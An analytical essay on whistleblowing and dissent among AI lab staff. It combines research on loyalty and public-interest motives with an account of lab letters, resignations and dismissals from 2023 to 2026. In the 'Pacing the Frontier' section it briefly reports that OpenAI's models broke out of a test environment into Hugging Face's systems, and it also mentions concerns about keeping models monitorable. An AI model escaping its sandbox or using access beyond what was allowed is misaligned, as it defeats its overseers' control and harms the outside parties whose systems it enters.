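The best data on actual whistleblowing come from the US government. Brewer and Selden's *Whistle Blowers in the Federal Civil Service* (1998) used surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects fair treatment in federal employment. It found that whistleblowers acted out of concern for the public interest, as the theory of public service motivation predicts. They also reported high job commitment and satisfaction, performed well, and tended to work in high-performing groups. These findings don't fit the common picture of whistleblowers as malcontents.

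*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) notes that reviews of the field had found no consistent link between personal values and whistleblowing. People who scored well on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing in hypothetical cases, but a field experiment found that such people were less likely to actually report it.

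Dungan and colleagues analysed the Board's 2010 survey, which 42,020 federal employees answered. Of these, 3,770 had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had told somebody with authority to act with 1,312 who had told nobody. They left out most of the others because those people had told only friends, family or co-workers, or somebody the survey didn't identify.

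Concern for others was the strongest of the 14 predictors tested. The survey measured it with statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each extra point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, reduced them by about 12%. In the comparison group, 57% had reported. For someone with a 57% chance of reporting, an extra point of concern for others would raise that chance to about 64%, and an extra point of concern about loyalty would lower it to about 54%.

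The loyalty questions asked whether people would worry about getting someone in trouble, harming their agency's reputation or damaging relations with co-workers. These questions don't measure loyalty to the agency's purpose. An employee of an environmental agency could score low on all three and still care deeply about clean water. The survey therefore supports both theses, because people reported more if they cared about society and less if they worried about their employer and colleagues.

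The result for loyalty was less secure than the one for concern for others, becoming only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Reporting wrongdoing may also lead people to see themselves as defenders of others, which would inflate the link with concern for others. The researchers tried to address some of these problems in a smaller study. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, they told 150 people from many professions only that they were taking a workplace survey, and the results were much the same. Participants also greatly overestimated how much organisational factors mattered and underestimated concern for others and loyalty.

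Organisational factors did help predict where people took their reports. Four in five of the federal whistleblowers reported only within their agency, and three quarters of those who went outside had also reported internally. A lab that hears about a problem from a regulator may therefore have already heard about it from the employee who reported it.

The survey's cases are not much like safety dissent at a lab. About 60% involved waste, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. Federal employees also own no shares in their agencies.

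Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, tested experimentally whether values change behaviour. They had 142 people write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and then rate how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to murder. Those who wrote about fairness averaged 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who wrote about loyalty. A repeat with 151 people produced averages of 4.67 and 4.30, respectively.

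The essays had the most effect when the offender was close to the participant. In the first experiment, willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after the fairness essays and 3.56 after the loyalty essays, while willingness to report a stranger hardly differed. The choice between fairness and loyalty may therefore be unusually hard at a lab where colleagues are also housemates and friends.

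In a further experiment, Waytz and colleagues had 157 online workers write about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then gave them a chance to report shoddy work that another worker had supposedly submitted. Those who had written about fairness were more inclined than those who had written about loyalty to say that the worker had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies (4.36 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale). But they had nothing to lose by saying so, and the offender was a stranger.

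Memories of real decisions fit the same pattern. Waytz and colleagues asked 135 people to describe a time when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a motive at 7.98 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.72, while those who had kept quiet rated fairness at 4.51 and loyalty at 7.55. Each group may have chosen the more flattering explanation for what it did.

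Loyalty to a small group can also encourage members to report wrongdoing by people outside it. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used the 2010 survey to study 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. Of these, 54% had reported it. The table compares employees who saw the least cooperation and teamwork in their work group with those who saw the most.

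| Who did wrong | Chance of a report from the least cohesive groups | Chance of a report from the most cohesive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the same work group | 61% | 48% |
| Someone outside it | 42% | 59% |

Bergemann and Aven think that members of close groups protect one another, and that they feel safer reporting outsiders because their teammates will support them. In an experiment, 294 American workers read about an imaginary team and said what they would do, and their answers showed the same difference between insiders and outsiders. If this carries over to labs, a close safety team will be good at challenging the product team's release but bad at challenging a flawed evaluation by one of its own members. A safety researcher who moves into a product team might become worse at challenging that team's releases and better at challenging the safety team's evaluations.

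More people say they would report wrongdoing than actually do. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% reported it when they had the chance. The 54% in the federal survey is much higher, perhaps partly because that figure covers only people who recognised what they saw as wrongdoing and remembered it.

Intentions and actions can also have different causes. In the federal survey, people who feared reprisals were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing, but this fear did not significantly predict who had reported it. A lab that asked its staff what would make them speak up could easily fix problems that have little effect on whether they do.

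### Optimal dissent

Staff can also restrain a leader without saying anything. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation of two people. A decision maker who knows the evidence chooses a project, and an implementer who may not know it carries the project out. Each personally prefers some projects to others, and "dissent" means only that these preferences differ. A 2005 draft described its subject as "passive resistance" in the chain of command.

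A simpler case with invented numbers shows how this works. A lab's leader must choose between launching a model now and testing it for longer. The evidence is equally likely to favour either choice. If the staff work hard, the choice the evidence favours succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. If they don't, either choice fails. The leader values a successful launch at 10 and successful testing at 6. The staff count the effort of hard work as a loss of 3.2. They see the evidence for themselves half the time, and otherwise know only what the leader has chosen.

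Suppose first that the staff share the leader's preferences. When the evidence favours testing, the leader expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 from launching and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 from testing, so the leader prefers to launch. Staff who have seen the evidence also expect 4 from the launch. That is more than the 3.2 they give up by working hard, so they work hard. The leader can therefore launch even when the evidence favours testing.

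Now suppose the staff value a successful launch at 6 and successful testing at 10. If the leader launches against the evidence, staff who have seen it expect only 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and don't work hard. The launch can succeed only if the staff haven't seen the evidence, so its value to the leader falls from 4 to 2. Testing is still worth 3.6, so the leader tests. When the evidence favours launching, the staff expect 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and work hard on the launch, even though they don't much like it.

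The staff's reluctance also makes the leader's orders more believable. Staff who haven't seen the evidence know this leader launches only when the evidence supports it, so they too expect 3.6. If they thought the leader would launch regardless, they would put the chance of success at 50%, expect 3, and hold back.

Too much disagreement is as bad as none. If the staff valued a successful launch at 5, they would expect at most 3 from launching and would never work hard on it, so the leader would have to keep testing even when the evidence favoured a launch.

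| Staff's value for a successful launch and for successful testing | Leader's choice when evidence favours launching | Leader's choice when evidence favours testing | Success rate | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6, like the leader | Launch | Launch | 50% | 5.0 |
| 6 and 10 | Launch | Test | 60% | 4.8 |
| 5 and 10 | Test | Test | 50% | 3.0 |

The leader does slightly better with like-minded staff, even though projects fail more often with them. A leader who controls hiring therefore has a reason to remove the check that dissenting staff provide. A board that cared only about project success would hire people who moderately disagree with the leader. In Besley and Ghatak's model, matching staff to the mission is better because it raises effort, but that model has no leader who might ignore the evidence.

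When staff quietly hold back, they restrain a leader who knows the evidence and would like to ignore it. But they don't explain why they are holding back, so a leader who doesn't know that a test failed won't learn it from them. Somebody has to tell that leader, and may suffer for doing so. Holding back takes less courage than objecting openly, but it leaves no record for a board or regulator to examine.

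The check also depends on staff being able to see the evidence. In the example, a leader with reluctant staff would be tempted to launch against the evidence if the staff saw it less than a tenth of the time. A lab that restricts test results to a few people may therefore weaken this check and also leave fewer people who could object. Replacing reluctant staff or automating their work would weaken the check too.

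### Purpose, company, leader and colleagues

The staff who restrain the leader in the example may be deeply committed to the lab's purpose, but they disagree with the leader about how to serve it. Commitment can therefore lead to silence or to dissent, depending on what people are committed to.

Waytz and colleagues recognised this ambiguity in their experiments. Loyalty might be to an offender, an organisation or society, and a whistleblower may believe that a report will help the organisation. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly describe whistleblowers as caught between loyalty to a colleague a report would hurt and loyalty to a society it would help. In three studies with 929 participants, they found that when loyalty was on people's minds, how abstractly they thought about the dilemma affected what they did.

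| Main loyalty | More likely to object when | More likely to keep quiet when |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | The lab departs from it | The lab's success seems necessary to achieve it |
| The company | A decision seems likely to damage the company | The objection itself would damage the company |
| The leader | Others obstruct the leader's plans | The leader made the decision |
| Colleagues | Another team is at fault | A teammate is at fault |

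The evidence is best for commitment to colleagues, for which Bergemann and Aven found both effects. It is less direct for purpose and company, because the federal survey measured concern for society and worry about an agency's reputation, not devotion to a purpose or company. The zookeepers who held their zoos to a higher standard also belong in the first row. The row about leaders is a guess, because none of these studies measured loyalty to a leader separately.

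Most people have several of these loyalties at once. The loyalties are often compatible, but they conflict when a lab's leaders change its mission. Suppose a lab recruited people by promising to delay any model that failed its safety tests. Its leaders now announce that the mission is to give everyone access to AGI as soon as possible, and they begin to treat delays as failures.

Staff who joined for the lab's original purpose can judge it by a standard it no longer meets, which the normative conflict model requires for dissent. They can quote the old promise to colleagues who joined for the same reason, and they can object as loyal members without siding with the lab's critics. An employee devoted to the chief executive may see the announced change as a sensible update, and one devoted to the company may care mostly about how it will look. A recruit who arrives a year later may never learn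 of the promise.

By changing the mission, the leaders have also created the disagreement that Landier and colleagues consider useful, because staff who matched the old mission do not match the new one. Their disagreement, like their resistance to reform, can check the leaders only until the lab replaces those staff.

The outcome is likely to be different when a critic thinks the mission itself is dangerous. Suppose the lab keeps all its promises, but the critic believes that nobody can yet build AGI safely and that the lab should stop trying. Staff who joined to build AGI carefully can cite the mission to challenge a careless test, but they can't cite it to support this objection, because the mission's premise is that careful people should be building AGI.

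The other sources of dissent are also weak here. Belief selection will have kept out most people who already agreed with the critic. A leader who wants to build AGI doesn't need special evidence to get staff who share that goal to work hard. An employee who came to agree with the critic would be siding with outsiders on the question that most divides them from the lab, and the Israeli experiments suggest that committed colleagues would punish this most.

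Some employees do make this objection. Those who care most about humanity's safety may have seen the lab only as a means to protect it. If they stop believing the participation argument, the commitment that kept them at the lab becomes a reason to oppose the lab.

In a New York Times article, Waytz and colleagues suggested that employers who want more whistleblowing could emphasise fairness in their mission statements, or present whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good. Frontier labs already appeal to the good of humanity, which should help staff who think their lab is breaking its word. But most of these labs also present their AGI work as a way to serve humanity, so the appeal is much less help to someone who thinks that work should stop.

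Commitment to such a mission should therefore make objections to broken promises more common and objections to building AGI less common. A researcher could test this by sorting a lab's internal objections into these two groups and comparing long-serving staff who joined for the mission with staff who joined mainly for other reasons. A total count of objections would not show this difference, because staff could argue every month about whether a model was ready for release without ever discussing whether the lab should build the next one.

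## What staff at AI labs did from 2023 to 2026

Labs don't publish the objections staff raise internally, so outsiders can't sort them into complaints about broken promises and complaints about building AGI at all. But there is a public record of letters, resignations and dismissals. The table shows what one would expect from the main events under each rival account.

| Event | If commitment holds people back | If commitment makes people object | If money keeps people quiet |
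|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 letter for Sam Altman's return | Staff put the company's survival ahead of its board's doubts | Staff side with whoever they think is defending the mission | Staff side with whoever protects their shares |
| Safety resignations of 2024 and February 2026 | Few people leave, and most of them go quietly | Safety staff leave first and explain why | People leave once their shares have vested |
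| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Staff sign if their own leaders seem to agree | Staff sign to hold their own lab to a principle | Staff who would lose most from a cancelled contract don't sign |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Many sign, since it demands nothing of their own lab | Many sign | Many sign, since a rule for every lab costs each one less |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Colleagues agree about the danger but carry on | Colleagues agree and press the company to change | Nobody leaves just before a vesting date |
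| OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026 | Colleagues keep quiet to protect their influence | Colleagues protest | Colleagues keep quiet to protect their shares |

When the accounts predict much the same thing, as they do for "Pacing the Frontier", the event isn't evidence for one account over another, however many people took part.

### The letter for Altman's return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought both men back. Altman returned within days.

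The signatories accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Protecting that mission was the board's job, so both sides could claim to be defending it. A simpler explanation for why staff signed is that they had money at stake. They expected to sell shares at nearly three times the previous year's price and would have lost that chance if the company had collapsed. The sale went ahead in February 2024.

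About nine in ten OpenAI staff signed the letter about Altman's dismissal, so a signature is almost no evidence of why any particular person signed. An employee would have signed if they cared only about the share sale, thought OpenAI's collapse would leave AGI to less careful companies, trusted Altman, or didn't want to be among the few names missing. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed even though he had voted for the dismissal as a board member.

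The resignations before the letter are more informative. *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* (Victor and Efrati) reported that three people quit on the Friday night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who ran a team assessing AI's potential risks; and Szymon Sidor, a seven-year employee. They gave up their positions, and perhaps unvested shares, before anyone could know how the dispute would end. This looks more like loyalty to Altman and Brockman, or a conviction that the board was wrecking OpenAI, than an attempt to rescue a share sale. But given their standing, they could also be fairly sure that Altman would hire them for whatever he did next. Because Madry worked on AI risk, it is hard to describe the dispute as safety staff against everyone else.

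If shares were the main motive for signing, employees with large holdings should have signed early, and recent recruits with few shares should have signed late or not at all. Nobody appears to have published the order of signatures together with each employee's shareholdings.

The letter succeeded because almost everyone threatened to leave at once, which overcame the collective action problem that defeats a lone objector. But staff used that power to restore a leader, and OpenAI's board lost three members who focused on AGI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's changing culture had begun before that weekend. The change of board seems to have largely confirmed them.

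### Resignations over safety

Jan Leike and Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike framed his complaint in terms of the company's purpose, writing that OpenAI was "shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity" and was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI. Sutskever was much warmer, and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024).

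Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence. His polite farewell to OpenAI is poor evidence that he agreed with the company, especially since it was still asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms. He may, however, have thought there was room for two careful companies.

By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, Fortune (2024) reported that October. SignalFire's figures suggest that about a third of OpenAI's recruits from 2021 to early 2023 left within two years. Safety staff therefore seem to have left much faster than their colleagues, which is some of the best evidence that people who care about safety act on that concern when a lab disappoints them. They had also argued from inside OpenAI, where Mira Murati, a senior executive who left that autumn, often had to adjudicate between the safety-first researchers and the more commercial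 team.

Still, Anthropic wanted exactly these people, so they had better alternatives than most of their colleagues. Managers may also have made their jobs harder. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He suspected that others had left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

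Many of those who left stayed in the industry. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, both went to Anthropic, although Schulman has since moved to Thinking Machines, another AI company. The July 2026 list of signatories also includes Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health until late 2025, as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic's founders were themselves OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about governance when they left, according to ABC15.

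Someone who leaves one frontier lab over safety and joins another has rejected an employer but not the participation argument. These moves fit the idea that commitment to the mission makes people quick to object when a lab falls short of it, but slow to object to frontier AI development itself. They also fit Besley and Ghatak's model, in which people who dislike a change of mission move to an organization whose mission suits them better.

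Safety staff who stayed at OpenAI to preserve their influence could not count on keeping it. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike left. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist", according to The Next Web. Later in 2026, the company's head of safety was also leaving as OpenAI moved safety work into its research organisation. Gizmodo remarked on the high turnover in the job of leading safety there.

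A company can have good reasons to merge a safety team into research, since the people who build a model can then hear objections earlier. But anyone who kept quiet in 2024 to have a say in 2026 was relying on teams that didn't last. In the model of the decision to object, this lowers V, the value of what a person would contribute by staying, and so weakens the case for keeping quiet.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma also resigned from the safeguards team at Anthropic, the lab that screens hardest for commitment, warning that "the world is in peril" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI in the same period. Sharma's departure is evidence against the idea that careful hiring prevents public exits. It is weaker evidence of a disagreement with Anthropic, because a person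 can think the world is in peril without blaming their employer.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

At the end of that month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies not to let the US government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused, and the defence secretary had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported an early count of more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories withheld their names.

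These numbers do not show that Google's staff were more willing to object than OpenAI's. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, so 50 or 60 signatures is a little over 1% of its staff. Four hundred signatures would be about 4% of Google DeepMind's workforce but well under 1% of Google's as a whole, and the early count did not separate Google DeepMind employees from other Google staff.

Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so an OpenAI employee who signed after that was agreeing with the chief executive. Engadget's account mentions no comparable assurance to Google's staff, which makes their signatures better evidence of dissent. The Google signatures are a weak test of the money explanation, though, because one military contract makes little difference to the value of Google's shares. OpenAI's staff had more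 of their wealth tied to a single company, but the small number who signed could reflect that, Altman's memo, or the company's smaller staff.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by lab staff came in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Its signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared each company's signature count with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by thezvi, includes his figures.

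The table's last column comes from a copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the same day. The copy lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Three of the anonymous signatories worked for smaller companies.

| Employer | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Anonymous signatories in the saved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 128 of 533 (24%) |
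| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 58 of 330 (18%) |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 67 of 191 (35%) |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | 11 of 62 (18%) |

The rates are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which is probably why the counts are slightly higher than those in the saved list. Using the saved list would lower Anthropic's rate to 9.6% and OpenAI's to 3.2%. The LinkedIn totals are a bigger problem because they include former staff who have not updated their profiles. OpenAI's total is well above the 8,000 staff the company reportedly planned to have by the end of the year. The Google total seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, so 1.9% is too high for DeepMind alone. Correcting these problems would not eliminate the threefold gap between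 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The statement is no evidence that Anthropic's staff dissent more than staff at the other labs, although more of them signed it. Anthropic's leaders also signed, and the company announced, "We support this petition". OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too, and OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development. Anthropic's signatories include recruiters and account executives, who took no obvious risk by agreeing with the head of the company.

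The signatories also didn't ask any lab to slow down at the time. An employee could sign while believing that their own lab should train its next model as fast as possible until every other lab agreed to stop. thezvi admired the statement for this reason, and thought its wording was close to the strongest that so many people, and such senior ones, would accept. Nate Soares, who has criticised Anthropic for not living up to its ideals, called it decent "by the standards of 2024" but said it was soft-pedalling. He thought phrases such as "to realize AI's potential" made a danger to everyone sound like a good thing that needs some extra care. The two largely agree that the organisers gained signatures by choosing words that people with very different views could accept, so the number of signatures partly reflects the wording.

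In 2025, one forum user guessed that fewer than 50 lab staff would sign a stronger statement. The July response makes that guess look less likely to be right, but does not refute it, because people willing to ask the government to prepare for a slowdown may not be willing to demand one from their employer. Some signatories went well beyond the text in their public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "an insane and suicidal thing to do", given that nobody knows how to control them.

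Signatories less often criticized their own employers directly. Swante Scholz of Google came closest, worrying that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Most of the others blamed competition, governments or the industry as a whole. People who accept the participation argument would write this way because they think the race is the problem, not their lab, but so would people who were choosing their words with their manager in mind.

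The anonymous signatures are better evidence of fear than the total number of signatures. Google's staff withheld their names most often, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have endorsed the statement. Google's staff still seem to have felt safer in July, when 35% of Google signatories were anonymous, than in February. More than 40% of the Google signatories of February's "We Will Not Be Divided" must have been anonymous, even if every OpenAI signatory was too. Anthropic's staff withheld their names more often than OpenAI's, although Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so some people were probably hiding from strangers online rather than from their managers.

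Not signing is no better as evidence of opposition. About nine in ten Anthropic staff did not sign a statement that their chief executive had signed and their company supported. They may have been busy, on holiday or uninterested in petitions. Counting the 97% of OpenAI staff who didn't sign as content with the pace of development would mean drawing a similar conclusion about the Anthropic staff who didn't sign.

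### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon, one of the named signatories, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He was 27 and had worked on training models for three years, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that more than 100 million people or accounts viewed within days. He was leaving the industry, unlike most of those who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 to work on safety elsewhere. Stanciuc adds that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

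Money does not easily explain Coxon's timing. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He could have waited two more months, said the same things and been much richer. He also still owned OpenAI shares, which might lose value if his warning led to strict regulation. Axios contrasted him with earlier critics, particularly at Google, who resigned after years at their companies and presumably after their shares had vested.

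A single case can show that money doesn't always keep people quiet, but not whether it usually does. Coxon's OpenAI shares may also have meant he could afford the gesture. And he had spent too little time at Anthropic to build the friendships and influence that long-serving staff risk losing when they object.

He objected to the race itself. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected companies under that pressure to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. His post challenged the participation argument, asking researchers who had built careers on it whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

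Experiments on political groups suggest that committed members punish this kind of dissent most, but some of Coxon's colleagues supported it. Hubinger agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

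They agreed about the danger but did not endorse Coxon's conclusion. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", though it was not clearly on track to align superintelligence. According to Nolan, Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. An employee can hold all of these views and still fully accept the participation argument.

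Their statements still carried a financial risk. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Staff who wanted to protect that price might have been expected to say nothing about extinction. Critics of the labs would reply that frightening claims raise the price by making the technology sound powerful, a charge Coxon anticipated when he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If the critics are right, a financial motive doesn't predict silence here, so the episode can't be used to test whether money explains what staff say.

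At least some of Coxon's backers later left their jobs. Benton left Anthropic and published his reasons. Zarkesh, who also left in 2026, published his letter to former colleagues. Neither departure can be attributed to Coxon, since the Hugging Face breach and much else happened in the same months.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation led three US senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin then asked Coxon to appear at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council was considering a package of AI safeguards and that Menin had urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward. A CBS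 News video shows Coxon standing by his warning in testimony.

Lichtenberg notes that people better known than Coxon had said much the same before him. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. But by September 2026, most Americans opposed building data centres rapidly, and politicians in both parties had noticed. Lichtenberg also describes how a claim, true or not, can spread mainly because people keep seeing it repeated. Coxon's huge audience is therefore not evidence that he was more credible than Leike or Sharma.

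Coxon's case may still have changed how other staff decided whether to object. In the model of that decision, p is the chance that objecting changes something. A person who saw senators respond to Coxon had reason to set p higher than someone who watched Sharma's warning fade in February. Staff might then object more often even if they were no more committed and no less attached to their shares.

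### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was coordinating with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to humans. Jasmine Wang helped lead a programme on making the case that a model is safe, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement used. All three had signed that statement by name. In total, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, some anonymously.

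OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives" and that they had acted in line with it. They deny leaking details of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and say the resulting article damaged their own work.

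| Person | The reason OpenAI gave, by their own account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and policies were still developing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

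Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, not in writing. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's claim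 that a "thorough investigation" preceded the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

Neither version is easy to check, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the three have an obvious interest in how people see them. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke rules that managers had long ignored. The important question would then be why OpenAI chose to enforce those rules in October. Comparing how it treated other staff who shared similar information with outsiders would help answer that.

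The three say they were hardly dissenters before OpenAI dismissed them, that they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that senior colleagues supported their work. What they did afterwards fits the model's prediction that people speak more freely once they have no position to protect, and the idea that a mission gives staff a standard to use against their managers. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They urge former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", and never suggest that it should stop building AGI. They close with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan staff had used in 2023 to support Altman.

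A company can easily agree with that kind of objection. OpenAI accepted every recommendation in principle but stood by the dismissals. The three had feared that the company would use their departure as an excuse to cut METR's access, so how it treats outside auditors will be better evidence of its commitment to the recommendations than its reply.

Wang warned that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", and called on employees to take a stand. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported continuing debate inside the company, which suggests that the dismissals had not silenced everyone in the first week. A chilling effect could also be limited to some kinds of speech, since people may feel free to discuss the future of humanity in public but still hesitate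 to email an outside evaluator about a particular test. Kokotajlo had described a chilling effect at OpenAI in 2024, yet hundreds of its staff signed the pacing statement two years later.

### How much leverage researchers have

The day after the dismissals became public, Curi (2026) argued in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers had become nearly as influential in the AI safety debate as Altman or Dario Amodei. The labs can't improve their models without these researchers, some of whom earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and very few other people can do the work. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

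Curi lists several apparent victories. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A source close to the Trump administration complained that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates.

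The evidence that researchers caused these changes is weaker. Some of it comes from researchers and other employees, who may overestimate their part. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so they preferred to shape it. OpenAI might have supported the same bills even if its employees had said nothing. Curi also described Coxon as having blasted Anthropic's safety practices, which makes that episode sound more like a revolt than it was, since Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead.

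The argument is most convincing for people a lab can't replace. Their objections are more likely to work because they can threaten to leave, and managers will hesitate to fire them. It applies much less to an ordinary engineer, a contractor or a recruiter. Scarce expertise also didn't protect Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A lab may find it easier to lose three safety researchers than three people who know how to train its next model. If so, the staff with the most leverage are those whose work is furthest from safety.

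Leverage also complicates the comparison between mission and money. If being hard to replace gives researchers both very high pay and freedom to speak, the richest may object most even if wealth itself doesn't encourage dissent. The fair comparison is between people who are equally hard to replace but own different amounts of stock.

### Staff who leave no record

All of these events involve people who chose to act in public, or whom a company's decision pushed into public view. Suppose 20 people at one lab think a release is unsafe and half of them say so publicly, while 200 people at another lab think the same and only 5% speak. A newspaper would report ten dissenters at each lab, even though objecting is fairly easy at the first and very hard at the second.

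Nobody knows how many staff at any lab have doubts, so nobody can calculate a rate of dissent from public letters and resignations. These also omit the engineer who persuaded a manager to delay a release, which is the most successful kind of objection and the least likely to make news. Also missing are people who raised a concern once and gave up, and people who left without explaining why.

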